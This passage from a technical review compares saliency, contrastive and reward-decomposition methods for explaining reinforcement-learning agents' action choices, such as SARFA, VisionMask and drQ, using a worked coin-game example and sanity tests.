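| Enemy on the right | 0, −4, 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Coin on the right | 0, 5, 0 | 12.5 | 0 |

The policy map doesn't show which action an object affects or whether the object raises or lowers that action's score. The enemy gets a saliency of 8 because it takes 4 points off Right, but it would also get 8 if it added 4 points to Left or to Stay. In the value map, the coin on the left and the enemy look identical because removing either changes the best available score by 2 points. Without the coin, that score falls from 8 to 6, and without the enemy it rises from 8 to 10.

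Full health has the largest entry in the policy map, although removing it leaves every action's probability unchanged. If *d*(*a*) is the fall in the score of *a*, *d̄* the average fall and *n* the number of actions, then

Σ *d*(*a*)² = *n* *d̄*² + Σ [*d*(*a*) − *d̄*]².

The first term on the right comes from a shift that all the actions share, which does not affect the choice. For full health, this term is the whole sum. Two agents that always behave identically can therefore have different policy maps, so the objection to the map of a single logit also applies to the policy map.

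Computing the squares from probabilities would avoid this, but Greydanus and colleagues used logits because logits gave sharper maps. With probabilities, the policy map would contain 0.32 for the coin on the left, 0 for full health, 0.55 for the enemy and 0.01 for the coin on the right. These entries would still have no sign and would not be tied to a particular action.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022) applies the policy formula to agents that output Q-values. For these agents, a shift shared by all the Q-values is a real change in predicted reward, but the formula counts it once for every action. With 18 actions, a change of 1 point in every Q-value adds as much to the map as a change of 4.2 points in a single one. A map intended to explain the choice of action can therefore mostly show changes in state value. The same study found that these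 maps depend very little on the weights of the output layer, the layer that distinguishes the actions.

An advantage of adding up the changes over all actions is that a zero means no action's score moved, so the agent did not use that region for any of its options. Finding a neglected feature this way doesn't require knowing whether each change was positive or negative. Greydanus and colleagues relied on such a zero when they examined an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. The map showed that the agent was not tracking a nearby ghost, so they looked at the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty for being caught.

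However, the zero applies only to the current frame. These agents have a memory, and the method leaves the earlier frames intact. In Pong, the map from just before the agent's winning shot highlighted the agent's paddle and hardly showed the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the movements of the ball and the opponent are fully predictable, so the agent needs little new information about them. The ball still matters to the shot, even though the agent can do without seeing it in one frame.

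### The signed change in one Q-value

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, keep the sign but follow only the chosen action. Their program finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with stored pictures of each type of object. It then paints over one object at a time in the background colour and computes

*w* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*ₒ, *a*),

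where *s*ₒ is the state without the object and *a* is the action the agent took. They call an object "good" if *w* is positive and "bad" if it is negative.

This method occludes whole objects, so in the coin game it gives the usual map for Left, which leaves out the enemy and the coin on the right.

Iyer and colleagues hope that such maps will eventually let a program write explanations like "I chose to go right to avoid the ghost", but their formula lacks the information needed for that explanation. Suppose a ghost on the left lowers the expected reward for going left by 10 points and, because it may give chase, lowers the expected reward for going right by 2. The map for Right gives the ghost −2 and marks it as a bad object. But the ghost contributes −2 − (−10) = +8 to the lead of Right over Left, so it is a strong reason for going right. "Good" and "bad" describe an object's effect on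 the reward the agent expects after going right, which can be the opposite of its effect on the choice.

The program that Iyer and colleagues use could supply the missing information without any extra passes through the network. The existing passes already produce the values needed to calculate how each object affects every rejected action, so the program would only have to store those values and subtract.

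Even a signed change can lose its sign through a small variation in the formula. The version of occlusion in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* gives each patch the score 1 − *Q*(*s′*, *a*), which differs from the signed change only by a constant. According to the study, the constant makes no difference once the map is normalised. Normalising does preserve the ranking, but it also hides which score meant no effect. Suppose the coin game includes the puddle that takes 1 point off Left. Rescaling the map for Left to run from 0 to 1 gives the puddle 0, the enemy and the coin on the right 0.17 each, the coin on the left 0.67 and full health 1. The only feature that counts against Left is now blank, and two features that have no effect look like weak support.

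### SARFA: comparing the chosen action with all the others

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) developed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) in *Explain Your Move* after finding that the two earlier methods highlighted too many pieces on a chessboard. They want a saliency score to have two properties. *Specificity* means the score is high if removing the feature lowers the expected reward of the chosen action more than that of the others. *Relevance* means the score is low if removing the feature changes the expected rewards of the other actions.

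These properties conflict for evidence against a rival. Removing the enemy from the coin game raises only Right, so Left loses ground. By the first property the enemy should have a high score, and by the second it should have a low one. SARFA combines the two in four steps:

1. Turn the Q-values into shares with a softmax, and find how far the chosen action's share falls when the feature is removed. Call this drop Δ*p*.
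2. Leave out the chosen action and apply the softmax to the remaining actions, before and after the removal.
3. Measure how much the remaining actions' shares have changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Convert it to *K* = 1 / (1 + *D*), which runs from 1 (no change) towards 0.
4. Take the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

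*S* = 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*).

A harmonic mean is low whenever either of the numbers it combines is low. Puri and colleagues also tried the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the minimum, but the harmonic mean best matched chess experts' judgments of which pieces mattered.

In the coin game, removing the enemy reduces Left's share from 0.84 to 0.12, so Δ*p* is 0.73. Between the two remaining actions, Right's share rises from 0.731 to 0.993 and Stay's falls from 0.269 to 0.007. The divergence is

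*D* = 0.993 × log(0.993 / 0.731) + 0.007 × log(0.007 / 0.269) ≈ 0.28,

which gives *K* = 0.78 and a score of 0.75.

| Feature removed | Δ*p* | *K* | SARFA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin on the left | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Full health | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enemy on the right | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Coin on the right | −0.11 | 0.45 | −0.28 |

SARFA gives full health a score of zero, a clear improvement on both earlier methods for explaining a choice. It also shows the enemy, which the map for Left did not. But it ranks the enemy below the coin on the left, even though removing the enemy reduces Left's share more. Removing the coin affects only Left and doesn't change the balance between Right and Stay, so SARFA doesn't reduce the coin's score.

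This ranking depends on Stay, an action that the agent would almost never take and that has nothing to do with either feature. If Left and Right were the only options, Right would be the only remaining action and its share would always be 1, so *K* would be 1 for every feature. The enemy would then score 0.86 and the coin on the left 0.76, reversing the order.

The relevance term is also unaffected by changes that shift all the rivals equally. An enemy that took 4 points off both Right and Stay would leave their relative shares unchanged, so its score would not be reduced. Evidence against the alternatives therefore counts for less if it applies to only one of them than if it applies to all of them equally.

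SARFA's scores also depend on the units of the Q-values, because it applies the softmax to them directly. If the programmer counted rewards in tens of points, every Q-value would be a tenth as large and the agent would still make the same choices. But Δ*p* would fall to 0.07 for the coin on the left and 0.05 for the enemy, so the enemy would no longer have the larger drop. Their SARFA scores would be 0.13 and 0.10, respectively. For a chess engine, the scores would similarly depend on whether evaluations are in pawns or hundredths of a pawn.

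### Negative drops

Removing the coin on the right raises Left's share from 0.84 to 0.95, so the drop is negative. Puri and colleagues state that every score lies between 0 and 1, but their formula has no rule for a negative drop and gives the coin a score of −0.28.

A harmonic mean only makes sense for positive numbers, so that number can't be read as an ordinary signed attribution, even though it may look like one. Suppose the coin on the right were worth 6.5 points instead of 5, which would make it a stronger reason against going left. The drop would be −0.35 and *K* would be 0.29. Their sum, the denominator, would then be negative like the numerator, so the coin would score +3.5, the highest on the map, even though it counts strongly against the chosen action.

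A program that uses SARFA therefore needs an extra rule for negative drops. Setting their scores to zero would keep all scores in the stated range, but it would hide the coin on the right, the only feature in the game that counts against choosing Left. Showing Δ*p* in a separate map would keep the coin visible.

The same gap affects maps for actions the agent did not take. Puri and colleagues show SARFA maps for the three best moves in one chess position, and the pawn on g7 stands out only in the map for a queen move that protects it. In the coin game, a SARFA map for Right gives the coin on the right a score of 0.20, since removing it reduces Right's share from 0.11 to almost nothing. Removing the enemy raises Right's share from 0.11 to 0.88, for which the formula gives a score of −6.4. A SARFA map for a rejected action can show what favored it, but the main reason for rejecting it falls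 outside the method's range.

In chess, SARFA also misses some reasons a rival move was not chosen, because it compares only moves that are legal both before and after a piece is removed. If a piece blocks a bishop's path, the bishop's move beyond it is legal only after the piece is removed. SARFA leaves that move out of the comparison, so the piece's saliency score does not reflect that it blocked the move. Puri and colleagues also note that their method cannot show that an empty square mattered, because it only removes pieces.

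### The pawn on c6

Puri and colleagues illustrate relevance with a chess position in which White is to move. The engine Stockfish moves White's bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen and a rook. A white knight on a4 protects the bishop there. The move doesn't work without the knight, so the knight is salient. Removing White's queen makes every move worse by about the same amount, so SARFA rightly doesn't mark the queen as salient.

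The disputed piece is a black pawn on c6. Removing it leaves the value of Bb6 unchanged but raises the value of another bishop move, Bb4. Puri and colleagues conclude that the pawn is not relevant to Bb6. On their web page about the method, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (2020), they explain that the relative value of Bb6 falls without the pawn only because the value of Bb4 rises.

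A contrastive attribution would give the pawn a positive entry for Bb6 over Bb4, equal to the full amount by which the pawn lowers the value of Bb4. The pawn has the same role here as the enemy in the coin game.

There is a good case for leaving the pawn out. It does nothing to make Bb6 a strong move, and a player who wants to understand the tactic needs to see the bishop, the knight that protects it and the pieces it traps. A chess position also offers dozens of legal moves, and White has separate reasons for rejecting each alternative. A map that included all those reasons could highlight most of the board, the fault that Puri and colleagues found in the earlier methods. Nobody in their example has asked about Bb4, so there is no particular reason to single out the obstacle to that move.

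The argument for showing the pawn is that the engine plays the move with the highest value, so anything that lowers another move's value contributes to the choice. If removing the pawn would raise Bb4's value above Bb6's, "without the pawn, it would have played Bb4" would be a correct explanation, and the pawn would be as decisive as the knight. If Bb4's value would still be lower, the pawn would affect only the size of the lead. In both cases, a player who had been considering Bb4 would learn more from the pawn than from the knight. Evidence against the rejected actions is likewise more useful to anyone checking whether an agent noticed a danger, because the danger often lies along a path the agent did not take.

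Both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. The pawn belongs in any answer to "why Bb6 rather than Bb4?" but not in an answer to "what makes Bb6 a strong move?". Puri and colleagues set out to find the features that matter to an agent "in taking action", which could refer to either question.

SARFA's formula doesn't consistently correspond to one of these questions, because its discount depends on how likely the rival was to begin with. If removing a feature moves all the remaining weight onto one rival, the divergence *D* equals log(1/*q*), where *q* is the rival's original share among the actions not taken. Right starts with a share of 0.73, so however much the enemy holds it back, *D* cannot exceed 0.31 and *K* cannot fall below 0.76. If the rival starts as one of 30 equally likely alternatives, *D* can reach 3.4 and *K* can fall to 0.23. With the enemy's drop of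 0.73, the score would then be 0.35 instead of 0.75.

SARFA therefore tends to hide reasons against unlikely alternatives and show reasons against the second-best action. This is a side effect of the divergence, and it contradicts the stated aim of removing features that matter only through other actions, though it may be a reasonable compromise because people are more likely to ask about the second-best action. A reader who sees a piece highlighted still cannot tell whether it supports the chosen move or obstructs the second-best one.

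### VisionMask: one map for every action

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, present VisionMask, which trains a second network to draw the saliency maps instead of removing one region at a time. They argue that testing regions separately misses their joint effects, so the regions highlighted by separate tests may not be enough to make the agent act as it did.

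Zuo and colleagues also want to use information about the rejected actions. An earlier method for image classifiers, Explainer, trains a similar network but lumps all the other classes together. They say this matters less for a well-trained classifier, which usually gives the wrong classes probabilities near zero, than for an agent, which often finds several actions almost equally good.

For each state, VisionMask outputs one map per action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The training procedure then makes two altered screens from each map. One keeps the highlighted pixels and replaces the rest with background, and the other does the reverse. The procedure feeds both screens to the agent, whose weights stay fixed, and adjusts VisionMask based on the agent's outputs.

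Let *a* be the action the agent took and *n* the number of actions. *z*(*i*, *j*) is the logit of action *j* when the agent sees only what the map for action *i* highlights, and *p̃*(*i*, *j*) is the probability of *j* when it sees only what that map leaves out. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms.

| Term | Formula | Lowest when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | −(1/*n*) log [exp *z*(*a*, *a*) / Σⱼ exp *z*(*a*, *j*)] | The map for *a* makes the agent choose *a* |
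| Negative | −(1/*n*) log [exp *z*(*a*, *a*) / Σᵢ exp *z*(*i*, *a*)] | The other maps give *a* a much lower logit than its own map does |
| Negative entropy | (1/*n*²) Σᵢⱼ *p̃*(*i*, *j*) log *p̃*(*i*, *j*) | What each map leaves out gives the agent no preference |
| Area | (1/*n*) Σᵢ \|average of map *i* − *a*_max\| | Each map covers a set fraction of the screen |

The positive term can highlight the enemy on the map for Left. If the agent sees only the coin on the left, it goes left with a probability of 0.91. Adding the enemy raises this to 0.95, because the enemy makes Right less likely. But the map has no negative values and doesn't show which action a feature affects, so the enemy would be highlighted the same way as the coin.

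Two of the paper's examples show this ambiguity in real games. In Super Mario Bros, the agent moves left and VisionMask highlights a Piranha Plant, a dangerous obstacle. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent fires and VisionMask highlights a pursuing shark. A reader who knows the games will infer that the plant is a reason not to go right and the shark is a reason to fire, but the maps highlight both in the same way.

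### What VisionMask's other maps can show

In any given state, neither contrastive term measures whether the map for a rejected action, such as Right, makes the agent take that action, even though these maps seem ideal for finding out what counted for and against the rejected actions. The positive term uses only the map for the chosen action. The negative term uses the other maps, but measures only the logit they give to the chosen action. Zuo and colleagues say they left out the remaining comparisons because their main aim was to explain the action taken.

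The map for Right can therefore satisfy the negative term by leaving out the coin on the left and full health, the two features that raise Left's score. A blank map would satisfy it equally well. Highlighting the coin on the right or the enemy does not help satisfy the term.

The negative entropy term does apply to every map, but it rewards a different property: the features left out of the map should give the agent no preference among actions. If the map for Right contains the coin on the right and the enemy, it leaves out the coin on the left and full health. An agent that sees only those two omitted features goes left 91% of the time. Preventing this would require moving the coin on the left into the map for Right, which the negative term penalises. The finished map depends on how training balances the two terms, but whichever term is favoured, it is not a map of the evidence about Right.

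Training on other states may help VisionMask draw maps for actions not taken. When the agent does go right, VisionMask has to highlight whatever makes it do so. The same network draws the maps for all states, so it may learn that coins on the right belong in the map for Right and keep highlighting them when the agent goes left. The map would then show what usually attracts the agent to Right. It would be less likely to show what deterred the agent this time, because deterrents rarely help to explain a move to the right. Zuo and colleagues measure fidelity only for the action taken, so it remains unclear how well this training carries over to the maps for other actions.

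The area term also poses a difficulty, because the printed formula uses the absolute difference from *a*_max and so penalises maps that are too small as well as too large. Yet Zuo and colleagues explain that a rejected action's map should be free to stay empty, since there may be nothing in that action's favour. With *a*_max at 10% of the screen, the setting that worked best in their tests, an empty map is penalised as much as one that covers 20%. If the program follows the formula, some highlighting in a rejected action's map may be there only to bring its area closer to *a*_max.

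The negative term also compares one action's logit across different screens, so adding a constant to all the logits on some of those screens changes it. As with single-logit maps, two softmax agents that behave identically could therefore have different VisionMask maps. The positive term avoids this problem because it compares actions on a single screen.

To answer "why this action instead of that one?", Zuo and colleagues then delete a highlighted object and let the agent choose again. Without the Piranha Plant, Mario jumps right instead of moving left, which is good evidence that the plant was a reason for moving left rather than jumping right. However, this method works only for the alternative that the agent switches to. The switch also doesn't show whether the plant lowered the score of jumping right or raised the score of moving left. Finding out requires comparing both scores with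 and without the plant.

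## The smallest set of reasons for one action over another

Deleting the Piranha Plant shows that it affects Mario's choice, but not whether the agent expected the plant to lead to a lost life, lost time or missed coins. A Q-value adds these together. *Reward decomposition* separates them by splitting each Q-value by type of reward. Researchers first used it to speed up learning. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) turned it into a form of explanation, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) refined it.

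### Comparing two actions by type of reward

The programmer first gives every reward a type, such as coins or injury. The agent then learns a separate Q-value *Q*_c for each type *c*, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value. To compare actions *a* and *b* in state *s*, a program subtracts type by type:

Δ_c = *Q*_c(*s*, *a*) − *Q*_c(*s*, *b*).

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list of these differences a *reward difference explanation*. A positive difference is a reason for *a*, and a negative one is a reason for *b*.

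Suppose that the enemy in the coin game matters because it injures the agent, and that the 5 points from full health are a reward for surviving.

| Reward type | Left | Right | Left over Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Injury | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Survival | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Q-value** | **8** | **6** | **2** |

The contrastive saliency map for this choice also adds up to 2, but it divides that lead among the objects on the screen, while the reward differences divide it among the types of reward the agent expects to gain or lose. The two coins, which are +3 and −5 in the map, become a single −2 in the reward differences because they give the same type of reward.

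Reward differences need no baseline or sharing rule, because the reward types add up to the total by definition. Their signs are harder to misread than the map's +4 for the enemy, because "+4 for injury" means the agent should lose 4 fewer points to injuries by going left.

### Finding the minimal explanation

A list of differences becomes hard to read when there are many types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which picks out a few decisive reasons on each side. Suppose an invented game has five reward types, and action A differs from action B as follows:

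| Reward type | A over B |
| --- | --- |
| Treasure | +6 |
| Injury | +5 |
| Keys | +1 |
| Fuel | −7 |
| Time | −1 |

A leads by 4 points overall. The explanation takes four steps to compute:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. This is the total disadvantage, *d* = 7 + 1 = 8.
2. Find the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than *d*. No single difference is enough, but treasure and injury add up to 11. The positive set is {+6, +5}.
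3. Leave out the smallest member of that set and add up the rest. This is the "just-insufficient advantage", *v* = 11 − 5 = 6.
4. Find the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is greater than *v*. Fuel is enough, since 7 is more than 6. The negative set is {−7}.

Together, A's advantages in treasure and injury outweigh all its disadvantages. Both are needed because each is smaller than A's 7-point disadvantage in fuel.

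Step 2 is easy to compute, because adding positive differences from the largest down until their sum exceeds *d* always gives a smallest set. If there are several smallest sets, the definition specifies the one with the largest sum.

"Necessary" has a narrow meaning here. The positive set shows that A's advantages are sufficient, but losing one of the advantages in that set would not always change the choice. For example, if keys counted +4 instead of +1, the explanation would still be {+6, +5} and {−7}, but A would win by 10 points to 8 even without its advantage in injuries.

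The formula also needs an exception for when all the differences are positive. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe both sets as empty in this case, which indicates that A is better in every respect. But step 2, taken literally, would select the largest advantage, because *d* is 0 and the sum of an empty set is not greater than 0.

These explanations can be very short. In the game that Erwig and colleagues used, an agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning may strike. Each of the eight fruits has its own reward type, and lightning is the ninth. In one state, the agent prefers right to up because three fruits together contribute 0.22, outweighing disadvantages of 0.20. One fruit is enough to explain its preference for right over left, contributing 0.14 against disadvantages of about 0.12. One reward type was enough for the vast majority of action pairs, although this is a single small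 game.

Comparing the chosen action with only one alternative helps keep the explanation short. Erwig and colleagues contrast their definition with an earlier one by Khan and colleagues, under which an explanation had to show that the best action was better than every alternative at once. An action can be better than different alternatives for different reasons, and such an explanation has to include all of those reasons.

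### Learning values that match the agent's behaviour

The separate Q-values are useful only if they predict the rewards the agent will receive. Whether they do depends on what the learning rule assumes about the agent's later actions.

| Learning rule | Assumption about later actions |
| --- | --- |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | Each component assumes the actions that are best for its own type of reward |
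| Decomposed SARSA | The agent keeps acting as it did in training, including its random exploratory moves |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The agent takes the action with the highest total Q-value |

HRA's components can base their values on incompatible future actions. In a grid game with cliffs, gold and treasure, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an HRA agent directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall. Its gold component's values were based on fetching the gold next, while its treasure component's values were based on taking the treasure. Taking the treasure ended the game, so waiting always seemed to offer both rewards.

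SARSA's components are accurate for an agent that still explores, but people usually see the agent after exploration has been switched off. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used SARSA to train an agent for a simple strategy game they built for a study with 124 people. The trained agent appeared to attack its own side only when it had no other option. Yet it often predicted heavy damage to friendly units even for attacks on enemies, because its random moves during training had sometimes hit friendly units.

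drQ avoids both problems. It finds the next action *a*⁺ with the highest total Q-value, then adjusts every component towards

*r*_c + γ*Q*_c(*s′*, *a*⁺),

where *r*_c is the reward of type *c* just received, *s′* is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the components converge to the correct values if the agent stores a separate number for every state and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in the cliff game, where the true values could be calculated, a network version came very close to them.

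Splitting the Q-value into components can also reveal faults that are not visible in the total. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some components that could only receive penalties predicted large positive rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to small positive errors that the optimiser produced early in training and the learning rule then amplified.

They also found that *shaping rewards*, extra points that guide learning, dominated the explanations in Lunar Lander. Near the landing pad, the agent fired its main engine rather than doing nothing mainly because of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The penalty for crashing hardly mattered, and they concluded that the shaping rewards almost entirely govern the agent's decisions. But the penalty may hardly matter here because the two Q-values differ only in the first action. If the agent can recover after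 doing nothing for one step, the risk of a crash is about the same for both actions and cancels out, even if avoiding crashes shaped the policy as a whole.

A reward difference also doesn't show what would have happened after the other action. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) therefore presents the difference alongside two short simulated runs, one starting with the agent's chosen action and one with its second-best action.

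### Integrated gradients between two actions

Reward types limit an explanation to things that earn or lose points. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, allow any feature of the future that a designer can define, such as the damage each type of unit will do. In their *embedded self-prediction* model, one network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if the agent takes an action and then follows its policy. A second network, *C*, combines these predictions into the Q-value. The agent chooses by this Q-value, so the predictions are part of the decision.

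Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward types and *C* adds them up. When *C* is nonlinear, subtraction no longer shows how much each prediction contributes. Lin and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, with the predictions for the rejected action as the baseline. If *x*ᵃ and *x*ᵇ are the predictions for the two actions, feature *i* gets

(*x*ᵢᵃ − *x*ᵢᵇ) × the average of ∂*C*/∂*x*ᵢ on the straight path from *x*ᵇ to *x*ᵃ.

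Suppose an agent predicts that going left will yield 4 points of treasure with a 100% chance of escape, and that going right will yield 6 points with a 50% chance. If *C* multiplies the two, the Q-values are 4 and 3. Along the path, the chance of escape averages 0.75 and treasure averages 5, so the attribution is −2 × 0.75 = −1.5 for treasure and 0.5 × 5 = +2.5 for escape. These sum to 1, the difference between the Q-values.

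The foil is therefore the baseline, as it was with the converted images. Swapping the two actions reverses the sign of every attribution. But with three actions, the attributions for A over B and B over C need not add up to those for A over C, because each pair has its own path through a nonlinear function.

Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if it is complete, meaning that its parts add up to the difference between the Q-values. The model differs from a network trained separately to describe the agent because the explained predictions determine the Q-values.

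The positive half of the minimal sufficient explanation works the same way with attributions as with reward differences. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, one agent near the right edge pushed left, and the main reason in the explanation was, correctly, the cart's position. In the mirror image of that state, the agent still pushed left, towards the nearby edge, and the reason in the explanation was the angle of the pole. The agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

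A strategy game built on StarCraft II gives a better example of evidence against the chosen action. An agent facing a large attack in the bottom lane had enough resources to defend itself, but spent little and lost. The attributions showed that the agent predicted a benefit from defending, but expected a larger one from the damage it would do later in the top lane. It had detected the danger but underestimated its importance. An unsigned saliency map that highlighted the attackers could not have shown this error.

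The extra structure hurt performance little. Over 10 training runs, the agents learned Cart Pole and Lunar Lander as well as standard agents did. In the strategy game, an agent with 17 features won nearly every match.

### What these methods require

Reward decomposition requires a reward that splits into meaningful parts. If a game rewards only winning, there is one reward type, and its difference is the difference between the Q-values. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the expected reward by time instead, which shows when the agent expects reward but not what the reward is for. Embedded self-predictions work with a win-or-lose reward, but someone has to design the features. Lin and colleagues argue that this effort is often worthwhile because saliency maps have no clear meaning and need subjective interpretation.

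The usual methods also require training the agent with the split built in. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, show why this information cannot in general be recovered from ordinary Q-values. In their example, two routes each give 2 points, so a Q-value of 2 doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. During training, they record the expected visits to each future state, which gives a split by place rather than by type of reward. The same argument applies to types, since one route might give coins and the other keys.

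Researchers can avoid retraining the agent if they have access to its behaviour as well as its Q-values. *CrystalBox* (2023) trains a separate network to predict each type of reward under a fixed policy. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it reports each part of the reward separately, then runs a simulation to see what the agent earns. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, both methods explain outcomes rather than the agent's own predictions. For the strategy-game agent that lost its bottom lane, an accurate simulation would show the defeat but not the over-optimistic prediction that caused it.

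Even a perfect split by reward type does not show where in the input the reasons lie. For example, "less injury" does not identify which enemy the agent is avoiding. To locate the reasons, Anderson and colleagues computed a saliency map for each reward type. They changed one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friendly unit into an enemy, and measured how much that type's Q-value changed. Brightness in the maps shows the size of the change.

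Keeping the sign and applying the same idea to the reward differences would combine both explanations. In the coin game, the result would be:

| Feature | Coins | Injury | Survival | Left over Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin on the left | +3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Full health | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enemy on the right | 0 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Coin on the right | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| **Sum** | **−2** | **+4** | **0** | **2** |

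The last column is the contrastive saliency map, and the bottom row is the reward difference explanation. The rows add up for any method that is linear in the explained output. The columns also add up if the method is complete and the two actions are equal on every reward type at the baseline.

### Experiential explanations

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022, revised 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and trains extra models beside it. Each model, called an *influence predictor*, learns from one source of reward, such as a goal or a staircase. It uses the absolute value of the reward, so it measures only the strength of the influence, and a label records whether the influence is positive or negative.

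When a user asks why the agent did not go up, the program simulates the agent's own route and a route that starts by going up. It averages each predictor along both routes and turns the differences into a sentence, such as "Going up passes closer to the stairs." This requires a simulator, and the averages do not add up to the difference between the Q-values.

The predictors also share HRA's weakness, because each predicts its own reward as if the agent will act to get as much of that reward as possible. For a negative reward, that means heading straight for the danger. If an agent walks safely along a cliff, drQ would predict no loss from falling, but an influence predictor would report a strong negative influence at every step. This influence measures how close the danger is, which may not be why the agent rejected a route.

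Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors match the agent's choices. In a small grid world, subtracting the negative influence from the positive one gave the agent's choice 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the two influences reached 76%. The subtraction reached 83% in states where at least one influence was above a set threshold.

In Crafter, a more complex survival game, the combined predictors came within about 3% of the agent's state values on average. This close match could hide large errors in the smaller influences, because a diamond was worth 50 points and every other achievement at most 1. It also does not test whether the predictors explain why the agent valued one action above another.

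## Tests of signed and contrastive maps against the model

Researchers can test a saliency map by changing the input or the network and checking whether the result fits the map. If a feature counts against the chosen action, removing it should make the agent favour that action more. If a map explains the choice between two actions, it should change when the part of the network that separates them changes.

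### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features from the input in order of attribution, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. An insertion test starts with an empty or scrambled input and puts the features back in the same order. With a good map, the output falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. The usual summary is the area under the output curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

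In the coin game, the result of an insertion test depends on the order of insertion and the output measured. The averages in the table cover all five steps, from the empty state to the complete one.

| Order of insertion | Left's lead over Right at each step | Average lead | Average score of Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive map, highest value first | 0, 4, 7, 7, 2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Contrastive map, largest size first | 0, −5, −1, 2, 2 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
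| Map for Left, highest value first | 0, 0, 3, then 7 or −2, 2 | 1.5 | 5.8 |

Ranking by size puts the coin on the right first, which immediately gives Right the lead. The test therefore detects a map that has lost its signs. The third row has two possible values because the enemy and the coin on the right are tied at zero in the map for Left. The map for Left comes first only if the test measures Left's own score.

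Deletion and insertion use only the order in which the attributions rank the features. Adding 10 to every attribution would make all the negative ones positive without changing either test's result. To check the boundary between "for" and "against", researchers have to remove the features with negative attributions and no others, and see whether the output rises. In the coin game, removing the coin on the right increases Left's lead from 2 to 7 points.

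### Removing negative evidence from photographs

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, ran this test on VGG19 with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Their method replaces one 8 × 8 patch of pixels at a time with plausible content, which a second network generates from the surroundings. It averages the class probability over several replacements and gives the patch the attribution

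log₂ [*p*(class, with the patch) / *p*(class, without it)].

VGG19 misclassified one photograph of an ox as a hartebeest, a kind of antelope. The map for "ox" gave the animal's face positive values and its horns negative ones, while the map for "hartebeest" gave the horns positive values. Yi and colleagues explain that every hartebeest in the training photographs has horns, but not every ox does.

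They then removed more and more of the negative evidence from test images, and the average probability of the top class rose. This result is partly built into the method, because a patch gets a negative value only if replacing it raises the probability. But the test also shows that the effect holds when many patches are removed together, which isn't guaranteed because features can interact, like the key and the door in the earlier game.

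Image artefacts probably don't explain the rise, because they usually make a classifier less confident. In a photograph of a ptarmigan, replacing part of the background with random values lowered the class probability from 0.44 to 0.16, while doing the same to part of the bird lowered it only to 0.19. Artefacts can therefore make irrelevant background look like positive evidence, but they would tend to hide negative evidence rather than create it.

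Yi and colleagues also show that the same evidence can support two classes. A snow leopard's face had positive values in the maps for both "snow leopard" and "tiger". Subtracting one map from the other would show which class the face favours. If the method used a single replacement for each patch, this difference would be exactly the change in the gap between the two logits, measured in bits. For the enemy in the coin game, the maps for Left and Right give +2.8 and −2.9 bits, a difference of about 5.8 bits, or the 4 points in natural-logarithm units.

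### Randomising the output layer

In a standard Q-network, all actions share the hidden layers, and only the output layer gives them different scores. Randomizing the output layer's weights should therefore considerably change a map that explains a choice. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this kind of test for image classifiers in 2018, and *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* applies it to agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite.

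The study compares five perturbation methods: occlusion, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME. For 1,000 states from each game, it randomises the network one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and compares each new map with the original on three measures of similarity. Pairs of unrelated random maps averaged less than 0.04 on these measures.

Most of the maps changed substantially, but the Greydanus-style map barely depended on the output layer. Replacing its blur with black circles made little difference, but using the change in the chosen action's Q-value instead of the sum over all actions made the map far more dependent on that layer.

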